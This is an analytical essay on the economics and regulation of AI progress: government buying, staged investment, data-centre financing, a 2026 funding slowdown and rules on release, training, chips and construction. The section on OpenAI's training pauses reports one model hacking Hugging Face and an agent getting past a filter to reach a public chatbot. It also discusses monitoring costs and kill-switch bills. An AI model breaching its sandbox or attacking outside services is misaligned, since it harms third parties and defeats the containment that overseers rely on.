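Anthropic still warns investors that customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute could also make investors more wary of companies that rely on government sales. Axios reported that venture capitalists had long avoided most start-ups with deep government ties because they found politics and procurement too unpredictable, and had only recently become less cautious.

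### A government that feels it has to buy

A government might also remove the limit set by customer demand. If it believed a rival state was about to get far ahead in AI, it could promise to buy whatever the leading companies produced, and they would no longer have to wait for ordinary customers.

Governments can buy very fast in an emergency. In July 2020, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine that regulators had not yet approved. Congress had already passed emergency funding, so officials didn't have to wait for the usual budget cycle. The first Americans outside clinical trials got the vaccine that December.

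Governments could also spend enough to fund the feedback loop. At its peak in 1966, NASA received about 4.4% of US federal spending. The same share of today's budget of roughly $7 trillion would be about $300 billion a year, almost three times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026.

But a guaranteed income won't necessarily make progress accelerate if it stays the same while models improve. A company whose sales rise by 7% per index point has a total of 1.04 in the earlier table. If the government matches the company's current sales with a fixed annual payment, the company can immediately buy far more chips and make faster progress. But the next index point then raises its budget by only 3.5%, and the total falls to 0.81. The total would climb back towards 1.04 as sales grew and the fixed payment became a smaller part of the budget.

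To keep the sum at 1.04, the government's payment would also have to rise by 7% per point, or about 2.7-fold a year at the recent pace of progress. A programme that began at $300 billion would cost more than $2 trillion after two years and nearly $6 trillion after three. A government could pay for one enormous expansion and perhaps another year or two of rapid growth, but not for indefinite acceleration. That limited support might be enough if the core loop were already close to 1.

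Such a buyer would also want control. Judge Gregory Katsas, upholding the Pentagon's decision, wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. A government paying most of a company's bills would probably ask for secrecy, security clearances and a say in what the company researched, and some of those conditions would slow the core loop. Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks connected with Anthropic's prospectus.

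So far the United States has acted like a buyer with other options. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the ban on Anthropic, citing the need to avoid judicial control over how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even in wartime, the government preferred losing access to a leading model to accepting the supplier's terms. It could do so because other companies were willing to sell, and the Pentagon said in June that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. If it keeps to that policy, a strategic race could bring the industry a great deal of money without guaranteeing that the government will buy from any particular company.

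## How investors decide and what a sudden stop would do

Customers pay for an AI model only once there are chips to run it on, and governments buy too little to make much difference. Until then, investors and lenders pay for much of the data centre construction, so they help decide how far ahead of its revenue an AI company can build. A data centre takes years to finish, but investors and lenders can change their minds in a few days.

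### Why investors release money in stages

Suppose a cluster of chips costs $100 billion and has a 40% chance of earning $200 billion and a 60% chance of earning nothing. It earns $80 billion on average, so an investor who pays for all of it at the start can expect to lose $20 billion. Now suppose a first stage costing $10 billion would show whether the full cluster will earn the $200 billion. The investor spends the other $90 billion only if it will. The investor then has a 40% chance of gaining $100 billion and a 60% chance of losing $10 billion, for an average gain of $34 billion.

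Some clusters would get no funding if investors couldn't pay in stages, because paying for everything upfront would be a bad bet. Staging slows investment, since the investor has to wait until the first stage is running and its products have had time to sell. Amazon's deal with Anthropic in April 2026 was staged. According to AllMind, Amazon paid $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones.

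In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho argue that this caution will slow the growth of AI companies' computing power. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion. A thousand times as much computing power would cost around $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and only then decide about the next one.

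### Why bigger clusters take longer

The wait between those decisions also gets longer as clusters grow. Lead time is the time between committing money to computing capacity and using that capacity. Edelman and Ho estimate it by asking what a company would have to buy or build at each level of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
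| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory from scratch | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A company can rent chips with a few days' notice, but buying tens of thousands takes months. If it wants even more, it runs short of buildings to house them, then electricity, and finally factories to make the chips. Overall, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time.

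Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times push the date to about 2035.

The waits can add up to a five-year delay if investors need to see results from each investment before funding the next, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. Suppose the company expands 2.2-fold in each round, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes four months longer than the one before. The first five rounds then take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months, and the company reaches $1 trillion during the sixth, around 2035. If it instead ordered each cluster before the last one had earned anything, the waits would overlap and the total delay would be less than two years. The forecast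 therefore depends heavily on whether investors wait for results.

Edelman and Ho give several reasons why they might not have to. With better benchmarks, or a reliable way to predict a model's economic value from its size, investors could work out what a cluster would earn before anyone built it. Companies can also build faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes a year or two. A company can apply for permits before it has the money, a government could pay for an emergency programme, and AI and robots might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho think it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, which would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to about 2032 in the calculation above. But they don't expect any of this to prevent a slowdown.

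Their forecast covers all of a company's computing power, not just its largest training runs. They thought companies could keep making those runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips. That would leave a smaller share for experiments, so a chip shortage could slow the search for better algorithms before it limited the size of new models.

Investors behave very differently in *GATE* (2025), another Epoch AI project, which simulates how AI automation would affect the world economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which let AI take over more of the work that people do. Output rises, and some of it goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that households can consume as much as possible over time. Edelman and Ho report that the best immediate investment in AI in this model is $25 trillion, more than a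 fifth of the world's annual output, a result they consider dubious.

Unlike any investor, the planner in *GATE* knows in advance how much computing power it takes to automate each kind of work, and it counts the benefits to everyone rather than only profits. Building quickly costs the planner extra, but the model doesn't explicitly include the years needed to build things in sequence. Optional settings make the planner uncertain about AI's returns or make it ignore some of the wider benefits, and either should lead it to invest less.

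### What companies spent

The best figures on actual investment are for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected them for the five companies that build most of the infrastructure:

| $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
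|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The forecasts date from June 2026 or earlier. The 2027 column is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since none of the companies had published a plan for that year. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and the last row compares worldwide spending with the American economy alone. Even so, the spending is large by historical standards. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and American railway investment averaged about 2.4% between 1865 and 1890, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh,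 2026).

Wachter and Wachter use this spending to infer what the companies believe about AI. They assume that the last dollar each company invests just breaks even. In their model, the best amount of equipment to own rises in proportion to its productivity, so a company that wants 2.7 times as much equipment must expect it to be 2.7 times as productive. They conclude that the companies expect a productivity increase of about that size.

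Annual spending rises sevenfold between 2022 and 2027, much more than 2.7-fold, because a company that expands has to buy the extra equipment on top of its usual replacements. Suppose a company owns 100 machines and replaces 28 a year. To own 270 a year later, it has to buy 170 extra machines as well as the 28 replacements. That makes 198, about seven times its usual purchases.

By itself, this jump in productivity would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over three years. Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps, which could bring the gain to as much as 58 points. But spending only shows what companies expect, and they may be wrong. A company might also overinvest because it fears falling behind a rival more than wasting money, in which case its spending is weaker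 evidence about productivity. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow in line with their investment.

The slowdown in investment that Edelman and Ho predicted has not appeared so far. The five companies' spending grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and their forecasts imply 98% in 2026. The 2027 estimate implies 44%, which would be the first slowdown since the boom began.

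Companies commit money to data centres years before they open. Meta raised the money for its Hyperion data centre in October 2025, and the site should open in 2029. Microsoft's commitments on leases that have not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, and some of those leases won't start until its 2031 financial year. Companies placed new orders without waiting to see what the old ones earned. By November 2026, OpenAI had signed contracts for $730 billion of computing, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). That is almost 50 times the value of the computing power it had in 2025, although the payments are spread over years and the total includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend in full.

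As long as orders overlap in this way, longer lead times should delay a trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years. Edelman and Ho's date of 2035 would become more plausible if investors began insisting on results first.

### Where the money comes from

Until 2024, the big technology companies paid for most of their investment with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. Investors had little say, because a company doesn't need a lender's approval to spend its own profits. By 2026, according to Stefan Hepp in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, the five companies' capital expenditure was on course to overtake the cash their businesses generated.

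They have filled the gap mainly by issuing bonds. They issued about $120 billion in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. In the first half of 2026 they issued more than in all of 2025. Another source is private credit, in which specialised funds lend directly to companies and usually keep the loan until the borrower repays it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) finds that these funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the big companies need between 2025 and 2028.

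Much of the borrowing doesn't appear in the big companies' accounts. In a common arrangement, a separate company builds a data centre, borrows most of the cost and repays the debt from the rent a big company pays. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing", because the big company has promised payments much like those on a debt.

Hyperion is the best-known example. Meta sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion towards a total cost of about $30 billion. Meta agreed to rent the site for up to 20 years from 2029 but can leave every four years. If it leaves, the owners put the site up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that this arrangement will cost Meta over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary bonds would have. In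 return, Meta avoids showing a debt that might hurt its credit rating and share price.

AI companies such as Anthropic find it harder to borrow because they have no public credit rating. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company that borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall. Hepp points out that this promise is weakest when lenders would need it most, because if AI companies stopped paying for chips, Broadcom would lose sales at the same time.

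Shareholders in AI companies could become very rich if AI progress accelerates enormously, but lenders would still receive only the agreed interest. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers. Lenders apparently considered AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that only extraordinary profits would justify. As AI companies rely more on debt, the feedback loop depends more on lenders, who gain nothing extra if it succeeds.

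### The autumn of 2026

In early November investors valued OpenAI almost 50% more highly than in March, but they were less willing to give it new money. In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). In late October it cut its target for a new funding round from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and some investors still reduced their contributions (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). By early November it had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion it first sought (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

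Then its sales stopped growing. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's internal target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, partly blames the poor reception of the company's newest model. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

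Two months is a short period, and annualised revenue is an informal measure that each company calculates in its own way. But the stall shows a problem with treating *y*, the response of a company's budget to better models, as constant. Customers compare a new model with the others they can buy, so a better model may bring in no extra money if a rival's is better still. One early tester of GPT-6.2 still preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and Google's newest model was taking market share.

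Stock market investors were nervous too. AI-related shares fell sharply on 30 October, at the end of a week in which investors questioned whether spending on data centres and chips would pay off, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*. When news of OpenAI's stall broke on 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 2.4% and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 7.8%, according to Zhuo and Chen (2026), in *钱”途未卜？*. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. Senators' harsh questioning of Nvidia's chief executive the day before also contributed to the falls.

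Yet Anthropic had no trouble raising money in the same period. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, set out a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for at most $64 billion. Demand was so strong that the sale raised $81 billion. On 4 December, the shares were trading 45% above the offering price.

Autumn 2026 brought a sell-off, but investors did not abruptly refuse to supply new money, as they would in a sudden stop. The two companies together raised about $90 billion within a few weeks. Investors mostly became more selective and favoured the company whose revenue was still growing.

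OpenAI's research was in no immediate danger either. The company expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, so the $9 billion missing from its funding round would have covered about ten weeks. It also had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. Before the round ran into difficulty, people familiar with it had described it as an "opportunistic" way to raise money before a share listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). The events of the autumn therefore show that investors can tolerate bad news about one leading AI company, but they don't show what investors would do if both leading companies stalled at once.

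### How a sudden stop would reach research

Fast-growing companies are vulnerable to a sudden stop because they spend investors' money before revenue from customers has replaced it. Suppose the imaginary AI company receives $6 billion a month from customers and $4 billion from investors. It spends $6 billion on computing, with $2 billion of that going to serving customers and $4 billion to research. Of the $6 billion, $5 billion is under contracts it can't cancel. It also spends $1 billion on staff and other costs and $3 billion on new data centres.

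| $ billion a month | Before | Investors stop | Customers also spend 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from customers | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Money from investors | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing it must pay for | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Computing it can cancel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff and other costs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New data centres | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Computing left for research | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |

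When investors stop funding the company, it can balance its budget by cancelling the new data centres and the flexible computing. Research takes a one-time loss of a quarter of its computing power, but no staff have to leave. The larger effect is on growth, because with no new chips on the way, only the core loop remains. That loop is roughly estimated at 0.59, which means progress would gradually slow. If it were above 1, progress would keep accelerating as long as the company could pay its existing bills.

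That condition becomes harder to meet if customers cut back too. In the last column, the company needs fewer chips to serve them, so research gets more computing power than before. But the company is now losing $1.2 billion a month. With $24 billion in the bank, it has 20 months to raise revenue, renegotiate its contracts or find a buyer. Its researchers might notice little until the money was nearly gone, and then lose all their computing power at once.

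Customers could well cut back at the same time as investors. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average in the year after earlier investment booms ended. The investor Steve Eisman warns that the United States would probably fall into recession if AI investment faltered, according to Zhuo and Chen. Firms under pressure from a downturn would have reason to scrutinize their AI bills.

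A sudden stop might begin with disappointing sales or higher interest rates. In early December, analysts at the investment bank Evercore told clients that the Federal Reserve might have to raise rates at each of its next two meetings. Higher rates would make data centres more expensive to finance even if AI sales were excellent.

The damage could spread through suppliers. Oracle has contracts to provide OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing and has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would have less money for its lenders and for Nvidia, and lenders would probably become more cautious about every similar project. In November, after raising $20 billion, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil the contract, partly through credit from its suppliers (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).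 The funding lets Oracle finish construction even if lenders become unwilling to lend more, but it doesn't ensure that OpenAI can pay for the computing.

A crash in share prices would not necessarily cut off lending. Hepp modelled a severe loss of confidence in which AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion. Losses on loans in that scenario came to only $60–140 billion, because a data centre with a solvent tenant can keep repaying its debt however far technology shares fall. Most of those losses would fall on private credit funds and their investors, such as pension funds, rather than on banks.

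Hepp also expects trouble to spread slowly. Private credit funds typically lock in investors' money for several years, so investors can't all withdraw at once as depositors can in a bank run. Some borrowers would fail to refinance, funds would struggle to raise new money, and developers would postpone projects one by one. AI companies would have time to adjust, but they might keep spending for months before realising that the funding was gone.

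### Which contracts would hold

A company under pressure would first cancel whatever its contracts allowed. AIStockWire counts about $670 billion of signed computing contracts for Anthropic, and classifies $442 billion as impossible to cancel and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The $442 billion includes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing, though it can leave those three deals if the supplier seriously breaks the agreement and fails to fix the problem.

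Anthropic's most flexible large contract is with Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the cost at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and InterCapital reports that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could save $15 billion a year by ending it, but SpaceX could also end it and take back the capacity if another customer offered more.

OpenAI's position is less clear because it has not had to publish its contracts, and most of the cancellation terms are unknown. It might be able to cancel most of its $730 billion in contracts, or almost none.

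Customers have promised the AI companies far less than the companies have promised their suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, but it had committed to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips. It has been trying to close this gap by offering lower prices to customers who sign multiyear contracts.

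Stopping experiments would save a company little if it still had to pay for the chips, even though research is the obvious place to cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A company that must pay for its chips anyway would do better to use them for research or, if its contracts allow, rent them out. Binding contracts therefore protect research as long as the company stays solvent, but they also make it more likely that the company will eventually run out of money.

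In practice, companies can renegotiate even a binding contract. A cloud company that forces its biggest customer into bankruptcy may recover only part of what it is owed, and will then have to find someone else to use the chips. Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, so if it failed they would lose money on their shares as well as on unpaid bills. They might well prefer to accept late payments or take more shares in place of cash.

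### Cheaper chips for the survivors

If an AI company failed, its chips would still exist. Hepp expects that if several large AI companies failed, used chips would flood the market and push prices down. That would badly hurt lenders who had counted on selling the chips, but it would help anyone who still had money for research.

Rents could fall a lot, because the owner of an idle chip gains from any rent above its running costs. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run. If half the customers disappear, an owner might accept 80 cents rather than earn nothing, even though that would never cover the chip's purchase price. A research team with a fixed budget could then rent two and a half times as many chips.

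Companies with plenty of cash and few commitments would benefit most. Long contracts protect a company against a shortage of chips, but if there were too many chips, a company bound by them would go on paying the old price for most of its computing while its rivals paid the new, lower one. Meta, for example, could not leave Hyperion until 2033, and would then have to pay if the site sold for less than the guaranteed minimum.

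Research might also become more concentrated. A surviving company could hire a failed rival's researchers and rent the chips they had used, which would give it more computing power than it had before the stop. The industry would have less money, but its strongest member might run the loop faster. This could happen only if someone still had money to spend, and the five big technology companies would be the most likely to have it because they have other profitable businesses.

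The surplus would not last indefinitely. Faster chips displace existing ones every two or three years, and an old chip eventually does so little computing for the electricity it uses that it isn't worth running, even if the chip itself is free. Chip makers with unsold stock would also postpone new factories. An advanced factory takes four to five years to build, so if they cancelled one during a stop in 2027, buyers might not notice the missing chips until the early 2030s, when demand could already have recovered.

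## Regulation and local opposition

A government can stop an AI company's sales faster than any investor can withdraw its funding. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it had to withdraw the models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

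How much an order like this slows research depends on what it restricts. Rules can touch the feedback loop at five points:

- **Release**: whether customers can use a finished model.
- **Internal use**: whether the company's own staff and AI agents can use it, including for research.
- **Training**: whether the company can make the model, and under what conditions.
- **Chip supply**: who can buy or rent advanced chips.
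- **Construction**: where companies can build data centres.

The point at which a restriction applies matters because, in the growth model, a company's core loop and indirect economic loop add up to just over the threshold of 1 if its budget grows by 7% per index point. The table shows what would remain under a complete ban at each point of restriction.

| What the rule bans | Core loop | Indirect economic loop | Sum |
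|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.585 | 0.455 | 1.04 |
| Release of better models | 0.585 | 0 | 0.59 |
| New chips or new data centres | 0.585 | 0 | 0.59 |
| AI research by AI inside the company | 0 | 0.455 | 0.46 |
| Training of new models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ban on release removes the extra revenue from better models, but the company can still use them for research. The effect is much the same as when a company chooses to keep its models internal. If the core loop were above 1, progress would keep accelerating under a ban on release or on new chips. A ban on training stops both loops, because a better algorithm can't make a model more capable until someone trains a model with it.

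Even a training ban would leave some room for progress. Companies increasingly build AI systems by connecting several models to other software, and they could keep improving that software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar point when it objects to rules that target individual models.

### Withdrawing a model from customers

The June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. Until then, the government had used them almost entirely for chips. Ten days earlier, the White House had set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the framework expressly creates no licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only. Stratfor's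 *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted users.

Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The company's annualised revenue was about $47 billion, so losing every sale for 19 days would have cost it about $2.4 billion. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because the order covered only two models. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third.

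A 30-day review before each release would also lower a company's revenue at any given date by at most about 9%, if that revenue triples every year. This figure assumes that the review delays all revenue, but older models would stay on sale, so the loss would be smaller. Every release would move by the same 30 days, so the gaps between releases would stay the same, and the company's researchers could use the new model while they wait.

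Rules on how customers use AI can have a more lasting effect on revenue. The Carnegie Endowment points out that such rules can deter adoption by raising compliance costs. If a hospital pays the same compliance cost for every model, its supplier earns less overall, but each improvement may still increase the supplier's revenue. If the cost rises as models become more capable, each improvement brings in less money, so *y* falls. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

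The legal basis for the June order is weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish it. The Harvard Law Review suggests that export law is a poor fit for a model that runs on its maker's own computers, partly because the government had already abandoned the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. The government formally removed that rule in November 2026.

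### Rules that reach inside the company

The June order apparently restricted Anthropic's own research too. About two weeks after issuing it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. This suggests that the order had covered those employees. No public estimate exists of how much research the order prevented, and the staff could presumably use older models in the meantime. An order based on nationality would also matter less once AI agents did most of the research.

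European law places few limits on internal use. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ calculations, and it may learn this before training ends. The Commission also expects companies to assess and reduce serious risks throughout the life of such a model, starting with its main training run.

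These duties apply to models that a company intends to offer in the EU. The Act's introductory notes exempt a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used a model only for AI research might claim this exemption, although the Commission could argue that the research was essential to the company's products. Either way, the company doesn't need the EU's permission to start training.

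California goes a little further on internal use. Since January 2026, its law has required the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on this type of rule. Writing frameworks and summaries takes staff time but doesn't stop research. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to go further and require that models be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

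### What happened when OpenAI stopped training

The best evidence on how a halt in training affects research comes from OpenAI, which paused some of its work twice in 2026. The first pause came after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes which work was stopped and which was restarted.

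OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Much of the work on the Astra model was also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research going first.

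The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in a filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the end of the pause to 1 October. Later in October the company said frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

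The pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all research, they would have delayed every later doubling of algorithmic efficiency by 25 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because most of the computing that Astra lost in August was for work other than research.

The safeguards that remained after the pauses could slow research more than the pauses themselves did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Suppose a company had to monitor all of its research computing at that rate. It would need another 20 chips for every 100 doing research, so a fixed stock of chips would do about 17% less research. Each doubling would take 20% longer, so one that used to take 12 months would take 14.4, an extra 73 days. This is a high estimate, because OpenAI monitors only some of its computing. Monitoring that took a constant share of computing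 would slow an acceleration throughout but wouldn't stop it.

### Controls on chips

Export controls on chips had long applied to physical shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

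The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when it launched in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several linked data centres. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

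Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, attributes this to unnamed sources. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its previous speed. But with more time between releases, Moonshot may put more improvements into each one, so the slowdown could be smaller.

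The chips' owners could rent them to somebody else, so the rule may slow Chinese companies while slightly lowering the price of computing for their American rivals. Takeoff speed depends mostly on the leading company, and if that company is American, the rule would do little to slow the takeoff.

Policy on chips has also changed direction quickly. In January 2026 the government loosened its controls by agreeing to consider individual licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie. It had previously refused such licences by default. The November rule came ten months later, less time than it usually takes to build a data centre.

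### Opposition to data centres

People who live near a proposed data centre often worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Local officials can refuse permission to build, and developers who expect a refusal may cancel first. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in early 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth about $85 billion.

The five biggest builders planned to spend $755 billion in 2026 alone, so $85 billion is about six weeks of their spending. The comparison is rough, because the five companies' total includes more than American data centres, while the value of a cancelled project may cover many years of construction.

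When a project is cancelled, the developer can often invest in another county instead. It then has to find land and apply for permits again, so the main effect is delay. The effect on research also comes later, since a cancellation in early 2026 would not reduce the supply of computing until 2027 or 2028.

A video that accompanies Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) mentions New York Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on AI construction. Developers can avoid a ban in one state by building in another, but if most states passed bans, lead times would grow across the country. This would delay the economic loop without weakening it, unless the bans also limited how much computing capacity companies could build.

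### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for its own proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

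| Proposal | Where it would act | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release, internal use, training | Government tests, safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Government approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mainly release | Outside evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models already running | Emergency shutdown |
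| Sanders's superintelligence ban | Training | Prohibition |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the first three bills. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

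A limit on the growth of capabilities would prevent self-sustaining acceleration as long as companies obeyed it, however strong the feedback was. A rule requiring human oversight could work like the imaginary company's approval rule, which slowed progress only after the first doubling.

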